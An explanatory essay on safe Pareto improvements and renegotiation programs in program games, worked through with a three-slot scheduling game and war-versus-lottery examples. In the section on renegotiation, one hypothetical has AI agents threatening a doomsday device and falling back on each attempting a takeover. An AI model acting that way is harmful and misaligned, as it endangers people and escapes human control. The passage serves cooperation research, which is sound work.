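# Safe Pareto improvements through renegotiation programs, and what the conditional commitments behind them require

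## Incompatible demands, conditional commitments and safe improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how players play a game that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It addresses a bargaining failure in which each side takes a position that makes sense given what it expects of the other, but the positions are incompatible and both sides end up worse off than if either had given in.

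Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduced SPIs for people who delegate a game to representatives whose instructions they can change. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025) extended the idea to players who submit computer programs that can read each other. In this setting, a player keeps the original demand and adds a rule for renegotiating the outcome when the demands clash. Showing that such a rule helps when everyone has it is fairly easy. Most of the theory is about the harder question of whether a self-interested player would choose to have it.

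### The Scheduling Game

The analysis always starts with a base game, whose actions determine the players' payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values an outcome. In the running example, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people ask AI assistants to arrange a meeting between them. They have three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both sides pick the same one. Player 1 likes slot 1 best, player 2 likes slot 2 best, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet at all. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

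| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players know the whole table and choose at the same moment.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off, and an outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Any meeting is a Pareto improvement on a mismatch, so a mismatch is not efficient. Slot 3 is not efficient either, since moving the meeting to slot 1 raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 and leaves player 2's at 1. Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient, but the players rank them in opposite order.

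All three meetings are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. If player 2 is going to slot 2, player 1 does best to go there too, even though player 1 would prefer another slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues reserve the term "bargaining problem" for games like this one, with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently.

Tossing a coin to choose the slot doesn't by itself settle the disagreement, because the players would also disagree about which coin to use. If both could watch the same fair coin, going to slot 1 on heads and slot 2 on tails, each would expect a payoff of 2. But player 1 would prefer a coin that lands heads three times in four, which gives expected payoffs of 2.5 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2, and player 2 would prefer one that lands tails three times in four.

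### Programs that read each other

A conditional commitment binds a player to act in a way that depends on what the other player has committed to. A shop makes one when it advertises that it will match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) also describes a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer whose type the other lawyer knows. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else, while a tough lawyer always fights. Hiring a flexible lawyer amounts to the commitment "I will be reasonable if you have committed to being reasonable". DiGiovanni and colleagues mention national climate bills whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' bills, and blockchain contracts whose execution depends on other contracts.

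Program games formalize this. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other's program as input and returns an action in the base game. If player 1 submits p₁ and player 2 submits p₂, then player 1's action is p₁(p₂), player 2's action is p₂(p₁), and the base game assigns them payoffs U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂). The players submit simultaneously, so neither can revise a program after seeing the other's. We assume for now that the programs reach a decision when run against each other, though ensuring this takes some care.

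The best-known program was written for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) started from an observation he credits to John von Neumann, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace this program to earlier work by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), and construct programs that can cooperate without having identical text.

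The essay *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of the work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, sets out the payoffs for three possible programs:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate only with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate only with a copy | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

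In the four cells at the top left, where neither program reads anything, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The copy-recognising program adds another. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs return "cooperate", and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, including one not in the table, the texts no longer match. The opponent's program then returns "defect", and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play the game only once.

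In the last two rows, the copy-recognising program's payoff to its owner is at least as high as that of "always defect" against each of the three programs. A player choosing between the two therefore has no reason to prefer plain defection, whatever they believe about which of these programs the other player will submit. This holds even if the players have made no agreement beforehand.

### Too many equilibria

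Tennenholtz showed that this approach extends well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can sustain any outcome of any base game in which each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them to. Both players submit the same program, which plays its part of the outcome if the other program's text matches its own and otherwise plays whatever hurts the other player most. Neither player can then gain by deviating.

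His players randomise independently, so they cannot reach some efficient outcomes. One is the fair coin in the Scheduling Game, because two players who each toss their own coin will sometimes miss each other. Kalai and colleagues proved that any two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least that hold-down amount, including pairs that require a shared lottery. The commitments are voluntary, so each player can still play the base game without making one.

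In the Scheduling Game, the worst that player 2 can do to player 1 is to pick slot 1 with probability 1/7 and slots 2 and 3 with probability 3/7 each. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3/7 in every slot. By symmetry, player 1 can hold player 2 to 3/7 as well. So every feasible pair in which both players get at least 3/7 is an equilibrium payoff for suitable commitments. These pairs include (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) from the coin flip, (1, 1), and even (3/7, 3/7), which is worse for both players than meeting in any slot.

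That abundance of equilibria does little to help a player choose a program. Suppose player 1 submits Tennenholtz's general program with slot 1 written in as the agreed outcome, and player 2 submits the same program with slot 2 written in. Each program is one half of a different efficient equilibrium, but the texts do not match, so both programs carry out the punishment and each player expects 3/7. The original disagreement about where to meet has become a disagreement about which program to submit, and punishing mismatches has not resolved it.

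DiGiovanni and colleagues observe that earlier work on program games and commitment games concentrates on the Nash equilibria of these games, whereas they study the failure to reach one. A theorem about equilibria establishes that good pairs of programs exist and are stable once the players have reached them. It does not explain how two players who prefer different pairs, and who submit their programs independently, would choose programs from the same pair.

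### Sensible demands that clash

Describing such a failure takes a concept that allows players to guess wrong. Let β₁ be player 1's beliefs, a probability distribution over the programs that player 2 might submit, and let β₂ be player 2's beliefs about player 1. A subjective equilibrium is a set of strategies each of which is best given its player's own beliefs. In symbols, player 1's program p₁ must maximise

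E[U₁(p₁, p₂)], with p₂ drawn from β₁,

and likewise for player 2. Nothing requires β₁ to resemble what player 2 actually does. If both players happened to be certain of the other's program, and right, the definition would reduce to Nash equilibrium.

Appearing in some subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement on its own, since a great many programs are best under some set of beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore aim for a stronger result, that whatever program a player was going to use, and whatever the player believes within certain limits, the program can be modified into one the player likes at least as well. The weakness of the concept is then an advantage, because the result does not depend on the players understanding each other.

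Their example of a failure uses the Scheduling Game. Player 1 thinks player 2 might submit either of two programs. With probability q, player 2 submits a yielding program: if the other code is exactly "always slot 1", play slot 1; otherwise, play slot 2. With probability 1 − q, player 2 submits "always slot 2". It is reasonable to expect the yielding program from an opponent because it gets the better deal against anyone prepared to give way and avoids a pointless mismatch with anyone irrevocably committed to slot 1.

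Player 1 can demand by submitting "always slot 1" or concede by submitting "always slot 2". Player 1 can also submit the mirror image of the yielding program, which plays slot 2 if the opponent's code is exactly "always slot 2" and slot 1 otherwise.

| Player 1 submits | Payoff if player 2 yields (probability q) | Payoff if player 2 plays "always slot 2" (probability 1 − q) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
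| "Always slot 1" | 3 | 0 | 3q |
| "Always slot 2" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mirror-image yielding program | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |

Demanding beats conceding when 3q > 1, so when q > 1/3. A program that identifies its opponent and demands or concedes accordingly can't beat the better of these two options here. Player 2 yields only to the exact text "always slot 1", and any more flexible program has a different text. Against every other text, both of player 2's possible programs play slot 2, which leaves player 1 with at most 1, instead of the 3 that the rigid program can earn.

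Suppose player 2 has the mirrored beliefs, with probability q, again above 1/3, that player 1 will yield to the exact code "always slot 2". By the same reasoning, player 2 submits "always slot 2", while player 1 has submitted "always slot 1". The outcome is (0, 0), the worst in the game, and the two programs form a subjective equilibrium.

Neither player has made a mistake in reasoning, and neither needs to have been very confident. At q = 0.4, player 1 expects 1.2 from demanding and 1 from conceding, so demanding is the better choice, even though player 1 sees a 60% chance that it will lead to no meeting. Both players thought a clash more likely than not. More flexibility on both sides would not have helped. If each had submitted the yielding program that the other was hoping for, neither program would have found the exact text it yields to. Player 1 would have gone to slot 1 and player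 2 to slot 2, and the result would again have been (0, 0).

So the ability to make conditional commitments does not remove the problem and may make it worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if players can see each other's decision procedures, an aggressive commitment becomes more credible and hence more tempting. Timing can also cause incompatible demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they learn that the demands add up to 120%.

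Skilled bargainers may also make incompatible demands. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, even two brilliant strategists may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, because there is no agreed procedure for choosing one. The essay on open-source bargaining makes a similar point about arbitrarily capable agents, who could start from different prior beliefs or handle the limits on their own computation differently. Better reasoning from β₁ and β₂ does not help much if those beliefs lead the players to incompatible demands.

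### What makes an improvement safe

If clashes will sometimes happen whatever the players do, one can try to make them cheaper. That is the purpose of an SPI.

Let f be a transformation that replaces player 1's program p₁ by f₁(p₁) and player 2's program p₂ by f₂(p₂). Each player's new program depends only on that player's own old one, so nobody has to know in advance what the other was going to submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues call f an SPI if

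- for every pair of programs (p₁, p₂) and each player i, Uᵢ(f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)) ≥ Uᵢ(p₁, p₂); and
- for at least one pair of programs and at least one player, the inequality is strict.

The condition covers every pair, including pairs that would have worked out well, and this rules out many well-meant schemes. Suppose both players replace their programs with "always slot 3". If they would otherwise have mismatched, both gain 1. But if they would have met in slot 1, player 1 drops from 3 to 1, so the change is not an SPI. The fair coin also fails, because a player who would have received 3 now expects 2. At an efficient outcome, neither player's payoff can rise without lowering the other's, so an SPI must leave the payoffs there unchanged. In the Scheduling Game, an SPI can therefore change the payoffs only where the original programs would have produced a mismatch or a meeting in slot 3.

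An SPI therefore doesn't depend on a judgment about who should get the better slot. If player 1's demand would have succeeded against a yielding opponent, it still does. Many other approaches to bargaining require the players to accept some standard of fairness and divide the gains by it, but players who disagree about slots may well disagree about fairness too. SPIs don't require the players to agree on how to split the stakes, which DiGiovanni's agenda lists as one of their advantages.

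The definition in terms of programs is broader than the original one. For Oesterheld and Conitzer, an SPI changes the game the representatives are told to play, and guarantees that every original player does at least as well as if the representatives had played the unmodified game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) likewise describes an SPI as a modification of a game that leaves all players better off with certainty. DiGiovanni and colleagues drop the restriction to altered games, pointing out that Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noted that other kinds of instruction can guarantee an improvement. All of these definitions require the improvement to hold whatever the default play would have been, and "better off" includes "no worse off".

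The standard illustration outside the Scheduling Game is a lottery that replaces a war. Two countries, A and B, would by default fight over a territory. They commit instead to a lottery that awards the territory to A with the same probability with which A would have won the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each country 20. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Each country gains the 20 that fighting would have cost it, and A, the stronger country, still gets 20 more than B, as it would in a war.

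The essay on open-source bargaining adds that the probability of winning has to be common knowledge, meaning that both countries know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Otherwise, both countries could prefer war to the lottery. Suppose the war would cost each country only 5, and each believes it would win with probability 0.6. Each then values the war at 55 and a fifty-fifty lottery at 50, so both would turn the lottery down. DiGiovanni's agenda describes a similar arrangement, in which the parties bargain as they would have otherwise and, if bargaining fails, honour the result of a simulated war.

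### Better afterwards, preferred beforehand

An SPI makes everyone at least as well off once all the players have adopted it, so economists would call it better *ex post*, or after the fact. This does not imply that each player would choose to adopt it *ex ante*, when deciding alone and without knowing what the others have submitted. DiGiovanni and colleagues treat that as a claim that still has to be proved.

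The gap is easiest to see in the inequalities. The definition of an SPI compares U₁(f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)) with U₁(p₁, p₂): both players have changed their programs, or neither has. Player 1 controls only p₁. What player 1 needs to know is whether

E[U₁(f₁(p₁), p₂)] ≥ E[U₁(p₁, p₂)], with p₂ drawn from β₁,

where player 2's program is whatever player 1 expects it to be, transformed or not. The definition is silent about the case in which player 1 changes and player 2 does not. And because p₂ reads player 1's program, the change itself may alter what player 2 does.

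This can happen even with the opponents already introduced. Suppose player 1 plans to submit "always slot 1" and considers adding a clause: if the other program contains this clause too, and our original programs would have missed each other, meet in slot 3; otherwise carry on as before. When both players add the clause, the clash between "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" ends in (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), and no pair of original programs leads to a worse outcome than it would have without the clause. But suppose player 1 adds the clause and meets the yielding opponent, who has not added it and gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". The opponent's program no longer recognises player 1's longer text and plays slot 2, while player 1's program still plays slot 1, so player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. On the beliefs used above, adding the clause lowers player 1's expected payoff from 3q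 to 0. Switching from plain defection to the copy-recognising program carried no such risk against the three programs in the table.

An opponent who reacts like that is perhaps a bit perverse, since the added clause takes nothing away from player 2, who could ignore it and treat the longer program just like the shorter one. Whether player 1 may assume that player 2 will do so is a question about beliefs that no definition of an SPI can settle.

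Players also have less contrived reasons to hesitate. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention the worry that a player willing to accept an improvement on a failed outcome loses bargaining power. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the other side may bargain harder once it knows that a clash will do less damage, whether or not it has joined the SPI itself. Even two players who both want an SPI may insist on different ones. Player 1 may insist on a rule that turns mismatches into slot 1, and player 2 on a rule that turns them into slot 2. Either rule would be an SPI if both adopted it, but if each player holds out for their own, they still end up at (0, 0).

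## A program that renegotiates to a single outcome

With the clause that player 1 considered adding, "always slot 1" becomes an example of what DiGiovanni and colleagues call a renegotiation program. Such a program consists of a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted without renegotiation, and a renegotiation function, which is a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When two renegotiation programs are played against each other, each computes what the two defaults would have done. If both renegotiation functions replace that result with the same outcome, the programs play that outcome. Otherwise, they do what the defaults would have done.

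### The renegotiation function

A renegotiation function, written rn, takes an outcome of the base game (a pair of actions) and returns an outcome. It has to satisfy two conditions, where uᵢ is player i's payoff in the base game:

- for every outcome a and each player i, uᵢ(rn(a)) ≥ uᵢ(a); and
- for at least one outcome and at least one player, the inequality is strict.

In the Scheduling Game, this allows changes only at the six mismatches and at the meeting in slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a function, here called the slot-3 rule, that sends every mismatch to slot 3, because both players might find this fair enough to use. A slot-1 rule, which sends every mismatch to slot 1, also meets the definition, since 3 and 1 are both better than 0, and so does a slot-2 rule. The definition doesn't require the replacement to be fair, or even efficient.

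For each default outcome, the function returns exactly one replacement, which we can think of as the improvement the player names. The program includes no second choice or counteroffer.

### The algorithm, line by line

Write d₁ and d₂ for the two players' default programs, and rn₁ and rn₂ for their renegotiation functions. With two players, Algorithm 1 of DiGiovanni and colleagues looks like this from player 1's side:

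```
Input: player 2's program p₂
1  if p₂ is a renegotiation program (with some d₂ and rn₂):
2      â ← (d₁(d₂), d₂(d₁))
3      if rn₁(â) = rn₂(â):
4          return player 1's action in rn₁(â)
5      else:
6          return player 1's action in â
7  else:
8      return d₁(p₂)
```

Line 2 computes the default outcome â by running each default program with the other default as its input. Line 3 compares the improvements that the two players name for that outcome. Lines 6 and 8 both fall back on player 1's default program to choose player 1's action. On line 6 the program's input is player 2's default without the renegotiation code around it, while on line 8 it is player 2's program as submitted.

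Suppose player 1's default is "always slot 1" and player 2's is "always slot 2", the pair that led to (0, 0). The result depends on what else the two programs contain.

| Player 1 names | Player 2's program | Line that sets player 1's action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 3 | Plain "always slot 2", no renegotiation | 8 | 0, 0 |
| Slot 3 | Default "always slot 2", names slot 3 | 4 | 1, 1 |
| Slot 1 | Default "always slot 2", names slot 2 | 6 | 0, 0 |

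Against the plain program, player 1 has nobody to renegotiate with and plays the default. When both players name slot 3, they meet there and each gains 1. When player 1 names the meeting worth (3, 1) and player 2 names the one worth (1, 3), both programs go back to their defaults because the two functions returned different outcomes, even though both players would prefer either meeting to a mismatch. The programs don't use slot 3 as a compromise, because neither function returned it.

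If the defaults don't clash, the renegotiation code has no effect on the payoffs. Suppose player 2 submits a renegotiation program whose default is the yielding program from before, which plays slot 1 against the exact code "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. Line 2 runs this default on the bare text "always slot 1", which matches, so it plays slot 1. The default outcome is then a meeting in slot 1, which no renegotiation function can improve on, so player 1 gets 3.

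The improved outcome can still be a conflict. DiGiovanni describes two agents negotiating over the values they will give to a successor. Agent A would demand a 50% share whatever happens, and agent B would demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands but specify the same fallback, in which each agent attempts a takeover and nobody uses the device. This conflict is less destructive, and neither agent has lowered its demand.

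### Recognising another renegotiation program

Line 1 seems circular. It checks whether player 2's program is a renegotiation program, but a renegotiation program is one that starts by running the same check on its opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the definition of each player's renegotiation programs refers only to the other players' sets of programs. With two players, that reply is not quite enough, because player 1's set refers to player 2's, which refers back to player 1's.

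The definition works because it specifies the sets jointly and by the structure of the code. A program belongs if its text has the form of the eight lines above, with some default and some renegotiation function filled in. Player 1's program can check whether player 2's text has that form without running player 2's program or knowing what it will do.

The form has to contain a description of itself, but logicians and programmers have long known how to write texts that refer to themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) mentions a model by Peters and Szentes (2012) in which each player submits a logical formula that can refer, by code number, to itself and to the other player's formula. Those formulas are not computable, but a renegotiation program only has to check a text.

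The programs also don't get stuck in a loop where player 1's program simulates player 2's program simulating player 1's. Line 2 runs only the defaults, which DiGiovanni and colleagues require to be ordinary programs without this structure, and line 3 only applies two functions to the outcome from line 2. The defaults reach a decision because of the general assumption that programs do so against each other.

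Recognition by form is less fragile than the exact copying that sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), equilibria based on exact copying are extremely fragile, because two slightly different versions of the copy-recognising program will defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python. Two renegotiation programs can have completely different defaults and still recognise each other, but the players must use the same form. If player 2 writes the same idea in another structure, line 1 treats the result as an ordinary program, and player 1's program uses its default.

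### When everyone renegotiates

By Proposition 1, if all players keep their original programs as defaults and add the same renegotiation function, the change is an SPI. Suppose the original programs lead to outcome a. Then a is also the default outcome of the new programs, and all players' functions map it to the same outcome, rn(a), which is at least as good for everyone. By definition, the function maps at least one outcome to one that is strictly better for someone. Two original programs that unconditionally play their parts of that outcome will reach it, so at least one pair of programs leads to a strict gain.

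The slot-3 rule raises both players' payoffs by 1 at each of the six mismatches and leaves payoffs at the three meetings unchanged. The slot-1 rule gives player 1 three times as much as player 2 after every mismatch, but it is also an SPI by Proposition 1, which does not rank the two rules.

The functions don't have to be identical for the change to be an SPI. If they match on some outcomes and differ on others, the players gain where they match and are no worse off where they differ. But if player 1 adopts the slot-1 rule and player 2 the slot-2 rule, and both leave every meeting unchanged, they never agree on an improvement. Nobody gains or loses, so the change isn't an SPI.

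### Whether one player would choose to renegotiate

Player 1 can't rely on player 2 to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the renegotiating version of a program still does at least as well as the original against everything that player 2 might submit, if players are certain that renegotiation won't be punished. This is their Assumption 4. The assumption concerns cases where the two programs don't renegotiate with each other, either because player 2's is an ordinary program or because the players name different improvements. Write p₁ for player 1's renegotiation program and d₁ for its default, as before. The assumption then has two parts:

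- *The opponent looks through to the default.* Any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit responds to player 1's renegotiation program as it would to the default alone, so p₂(p₁) = p₂(d₁).
- *Player 1's own program does the same.* If d₁ is a program that player 1 would use in a subjective equilibrium, it responds to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default, so d₁(p₂) = d₁(d₂).

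Only ordinary programs can violate the condition on opponents. A renegotiation program for player 2 that names a different improvement satisfies it, because the program plays d₂(d₁) in both cases, by line 6 in one and by line 8 in the other.

The authors justify the assumption on the grounds that a renegotiation program treats an ordinary program exactly as its default would. They argue that it would be strange for players to respond differently to programs that treat them the same way, and in particular to punish willingness to renegotiate. The essay on open-source bargaining gives the same reason for the condition on a player's own program.

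Proposition 2 concerns a game in which players can submit either ordinary programs or renegotiation programs. By this proposition, for any subjective equilibrium in which at least one player submits an ordinary program, there is another subjective equilibrium, with the same beliefs, in which every player uses a renegotiation program. Players who already use renegotiation programs change nothing. The others make their old program the default and add any renegotiation function.

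The proof compares player 1's original program, d₁, with its renegotiating version in each of the situations that could arise.

- If player 2 submits an ordinary program, the new version reaches line 8 and plays d₁(p₂), just as the original would have. By the condition on opponents, player 2's program also responds as before. The outcome is the same.
- If player 2 renegotiates but names a different improvement, the new version reaches line 6. The players end up at the default outcome, with player 1 playing d₁(d₂) and player 2 playing d₂(d₁). If player 1 had submitted d₁ by itself, player 2's program would have reached line 8 and also played d₂(d₁), while player 1 would have played d₁(p₂). The condition on player 1's own program makes this equal to d₁(d₂), so again the outcome is the same.
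- If player 2 renegotiates and names the same improvement, the players move from the default outcome to one that is at least as good for player 1. The default outcome was already worth as much to player 1 as submitting d₁ alone.

The new version therefore does at least as well against every program that player 1 considers possible. Player 1 doesn't need to know how likely each of those programs is. The same argument applies to player 2.

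The proof needs the condition on player 1's own program. Suppose player 1's original program gives way to a renegotiation program whose default is "always slot 2", but stands firm against plain "always slot 2". This could be optimal if player 1 is sure that player 2 will not submit the plain program. But if player 1 adds a renegotiation function, line 2 runs the original program on the plain default, so the original program stands firm. If the players then name different improvements, player 1 gets 0 instead of the 1 that the original program would have earned.

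Proposition 2 shows that players lose nothing by renegotiating, but not that they will renegotiate. The original program was already the best one available, and its renegotiating versions were among the available programs, so the two must have equal expected payoffs. To conclude that players always renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player picks the renegotiation program when expected payoffs are tied. They find this plausible because players would, all else equal, prefer strategies that leave more opportunities for coordination. A small payoff penalty for writing or checking the longer program would break the tie in favor of the original.

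Player 1 doesn't need the tie-breaking premise if renegotiation offers some chance of a gain. Suppose player 2 yields to "always slot 1" with probability 0.4, whether or not the demand comes inside a renegotiation program, and otherwise insists on slot 2. Plain "always slot 1" is then worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Suppose also that half of the insistent opponents have renegotiation programs that name slot 3. The renegotiating version of "always slot 1", with the slot-3 rule, meets such an opponent with probability 0.3 and gets 1 instead of 0, which raises its worth to 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. The premise matters only to players who see no chance of gaining from renegotiation. The two players who clashed in the Scheduling Game were in that position, since neither considered it possible that the other would renegotiate.

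### Opponents who match the exact code

Those two players raise a more serious difficulty. Player 1 hoped to meet a program that yields to "always slot 1", but that program, read literally, no longer yields once "always slot 1" includes a renegotiation clause. Assumption 4 requires it to yield to the renegotiating version as well.

The beliefs that caused the clash therefore violate the assumption, and the conclusion of Proposition 2 also fails. Any renegotiation program's text differs from "always slot 1", so the yielding program plays slot 2 against all of them. Player 1 then gets at most 1 from any renegotiation program, while plain "always slot 1" is worth 3q. When q > 1/3, player 1 strictly prefers "always slot 1", and no rule about ties can reverse that. Player 2's position is symmetric. Both players could do better if both renegotiated to slot 3, as DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest,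 but with these beliefs neither would choose to.

The paper's definitions leave some room for a more charitable reading. An ordinary program for player 2 is at first a function of player 1's ordinary programs only, and renegotiation programs are introduced later. So the yielding program's response to a renegotiation program is, strictly speaking, undefined until someone extends its definition. The "otherwise" in its code suggests slot 2, but one could also extend it to look at the default and play slot 1. The essay on open-source bargaining says that programs' internal workings don't matter, and that a lookup table from programs to actions is enough. Such a table would have separate entries for "always slot 1" and for its renegotiating version. Assumption 4 requires player 1 to be certain that player 2 responds the same way to both, but the framework doesn't guarantee this.

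The kinder reading serves player 2's own interests. Against an ordinary program, the plain and renegotiating versions of "always slot 1" both always play slot 1, so player 2 has the same reason to give way to either. A more careful version of player 2's program would play slot 1 if the other code is "always slot 1" or a renegotiation program with that default, and slot 2 otherwise.

If each player expects this more careful program in place of the literal one, the assumption holds. Both versions of "always slot 1" are then worth 3q to player 1, who by the tie-breaking premise chooses the one that renegotiates. The same goes for player 2, and if both use the slot-3 rule, the clash ends at (1, 1). This repairs the example, but it requires the programs of players who don't renegotiate to recognise a renegotiation program and find the default inside it.

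This may be a lot to expect from programs that compare text. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls equilibria between exact copies brittle and describes research on more robust ways to cooperate. It also considers whether players who use different robust methods would still cooperate with each other. A player who is confident but not certain that the other side looks through to the default can't rely on Proposition 2, and has to weigh the risk that it doesn't.

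To see how much confidence is needed, take q = 0.4 again. Let s be the share of yielding opponents who insist on an exact match, and m the share of opponents demanding slot 2 who are renegotiators naming slot 3. With the slot-3 rule, the renegotiating version of "always slot 1" is worth 1.2(1 − s) + 0.6m, against 1.2 for the plain version, so it is better only if m is more than twice s. If one yielding opponent in ten insists on an exact match, more than one in five of the demanding opponents would have to be a renegotiator who names slot 3. If player 1 expects no renegotiators at all, even a tiny chance of meeting an opponent who insists on an exact match is a reason not to renegotiate.

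An exact matcher does this damage by accident, but an opponent might also deliberately demand more from renegotiators, which raises separate questions about incentives.

### Naming the same improvement

Even if every opponent looks through to the default, the players gain only if their renegotiation functions return the same outcome, and Proposition 2 lets each player choose any function. Suppose the defaults clash and each player names a slot. If both name the same slot, they receive the payoffs for meeting then; otherwise they get (0, 0). The payoffs are the same as in the original Scheduling Game, but the players now name slots instead of going to them.

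The players can therefore fail in the same way as before. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will name slot 3 with probability 0.6, slot 1 with probability 0.3 and slot 2 with probability 0.1. Naming slot 3 has an expected value of 0.6 for player 1, but naming slot 1 has an expected value of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so player 1 names slot 1. With mirrored beliefs, player 2 names slot 2. They end up with no meeting, even though each thought the other would most likely name slot 3.

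The same difficulty arises when countries try to replace a war with a lottery. In an example from the essay on open-source bargaining, country A accepts only a lottery that matches its chances of winning the war, and country B accepts only a different one, such as an even chance for each side. Either lottery would spare both countries the damage of fighting, but they fight because they don't accept the same one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It is hard to avoid under Algorithm 1 because a player whose first choice is slot 1 but who would accept slot 3 can name only one of them.

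## Renegotiation sets and the agreement set

DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that, because of the SPI selection problem, renegotiation partly reproduces the coordination problem it is meant to solve. But players can do better than under Algorithm 1 if each announces a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one.

### Disagreeing about which improvement to use

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the problem with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both claim a desert. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. Under one SPI, their delegates press the same claims without armies, so a clash does no harm. Suppose there is a second unarmed way to claim the desert, which differs only in that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries use this method. Replacing the war with this outcome is also an SPI. Aliceland prefers the second SPI, and Bobbesia prefers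 the first.

Players may not know which SPI they prefer. One SPI might mostly improve the worst clash while another mostly improves the other outcomes. To compare them, a player needs to estimate how likely each outcome is, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's players are unable or unwilling to do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that the difficulty "cannot be denied", but they suggest that a player can benefit from SPIs without resolving it. The player can accept whatever SPI the other player demands, provided that it cannot be safely improved further. In the Scheduling Game, a player 2 who does this gets at least 1 after any clash, instead of 0. But a player 1 who expects this will name slot 1 every time, and if both players wait for the other's demand, neither will make one.

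They also mention focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. If the game is symmetric, the players might settle on a symmetric SPI. But symmetry doesn't single out one rule in the Scheduling Game, because the slot-3 rule and a rule that replaces every mismatch with a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 are both symmetric. Even if one rule stood out, players might still gamble on their own favourites, as they did earlier when they named slots 1 and 2.

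### Accepting more than one outcome

Suppose each player's program can return several replacements for a default outcome instead of one. The player's renegotiation set for that default contains these replacements, which are the improvements on the default that the player is willing to accept. The agreement set is the intersection of the players' renegotiation sets, so it contains the outcomes that everyone accepts. If it is empty, the players carry out their defaults. Otherwise, a selection function that both programs share picks one outcome from it.

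The selection function must pick an outcome that is efficient within the agreement set. That outcome may be inefficient in the base game, since the players may have refused every outcome that improves on it.

Suppose the defaults clash at (0, 0) and player 1 accepts every improvement that gives player 2 at most 1. Of the three meetings, player 1's set includes slots 1 and 3. If player 2 likewise accepts only improvements that give player 1 at most 1, player 2's set includes slots 2 and 3. Both players accept slot 3, so they meet there and get (1, 1). If player 2 also accepts slot 1, the agreement set contains slots 1 and 3. Slot 1 is a Pareto improvement on slot 3, so every selection function picks it, and the payoffs are (3, 1).

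Under Algorithm 1, player 1 would have had to choose between these two slots in advance:

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3 | Player 2 accepts slots 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only slot 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Only slot 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Slots 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |

By accepting both slots, player 1 does as well as with the better single name against either opponent. Player 1 gets 1 less by naming only slot 1 against the less accommodating opponent, and 2 less by naming only slot 3 against the more accommodating one. If player 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that player 2 accepts slot 1, the expected payoff is 0.6 from naming only slot 1, 1 from naming only slot 3, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from accepting both.

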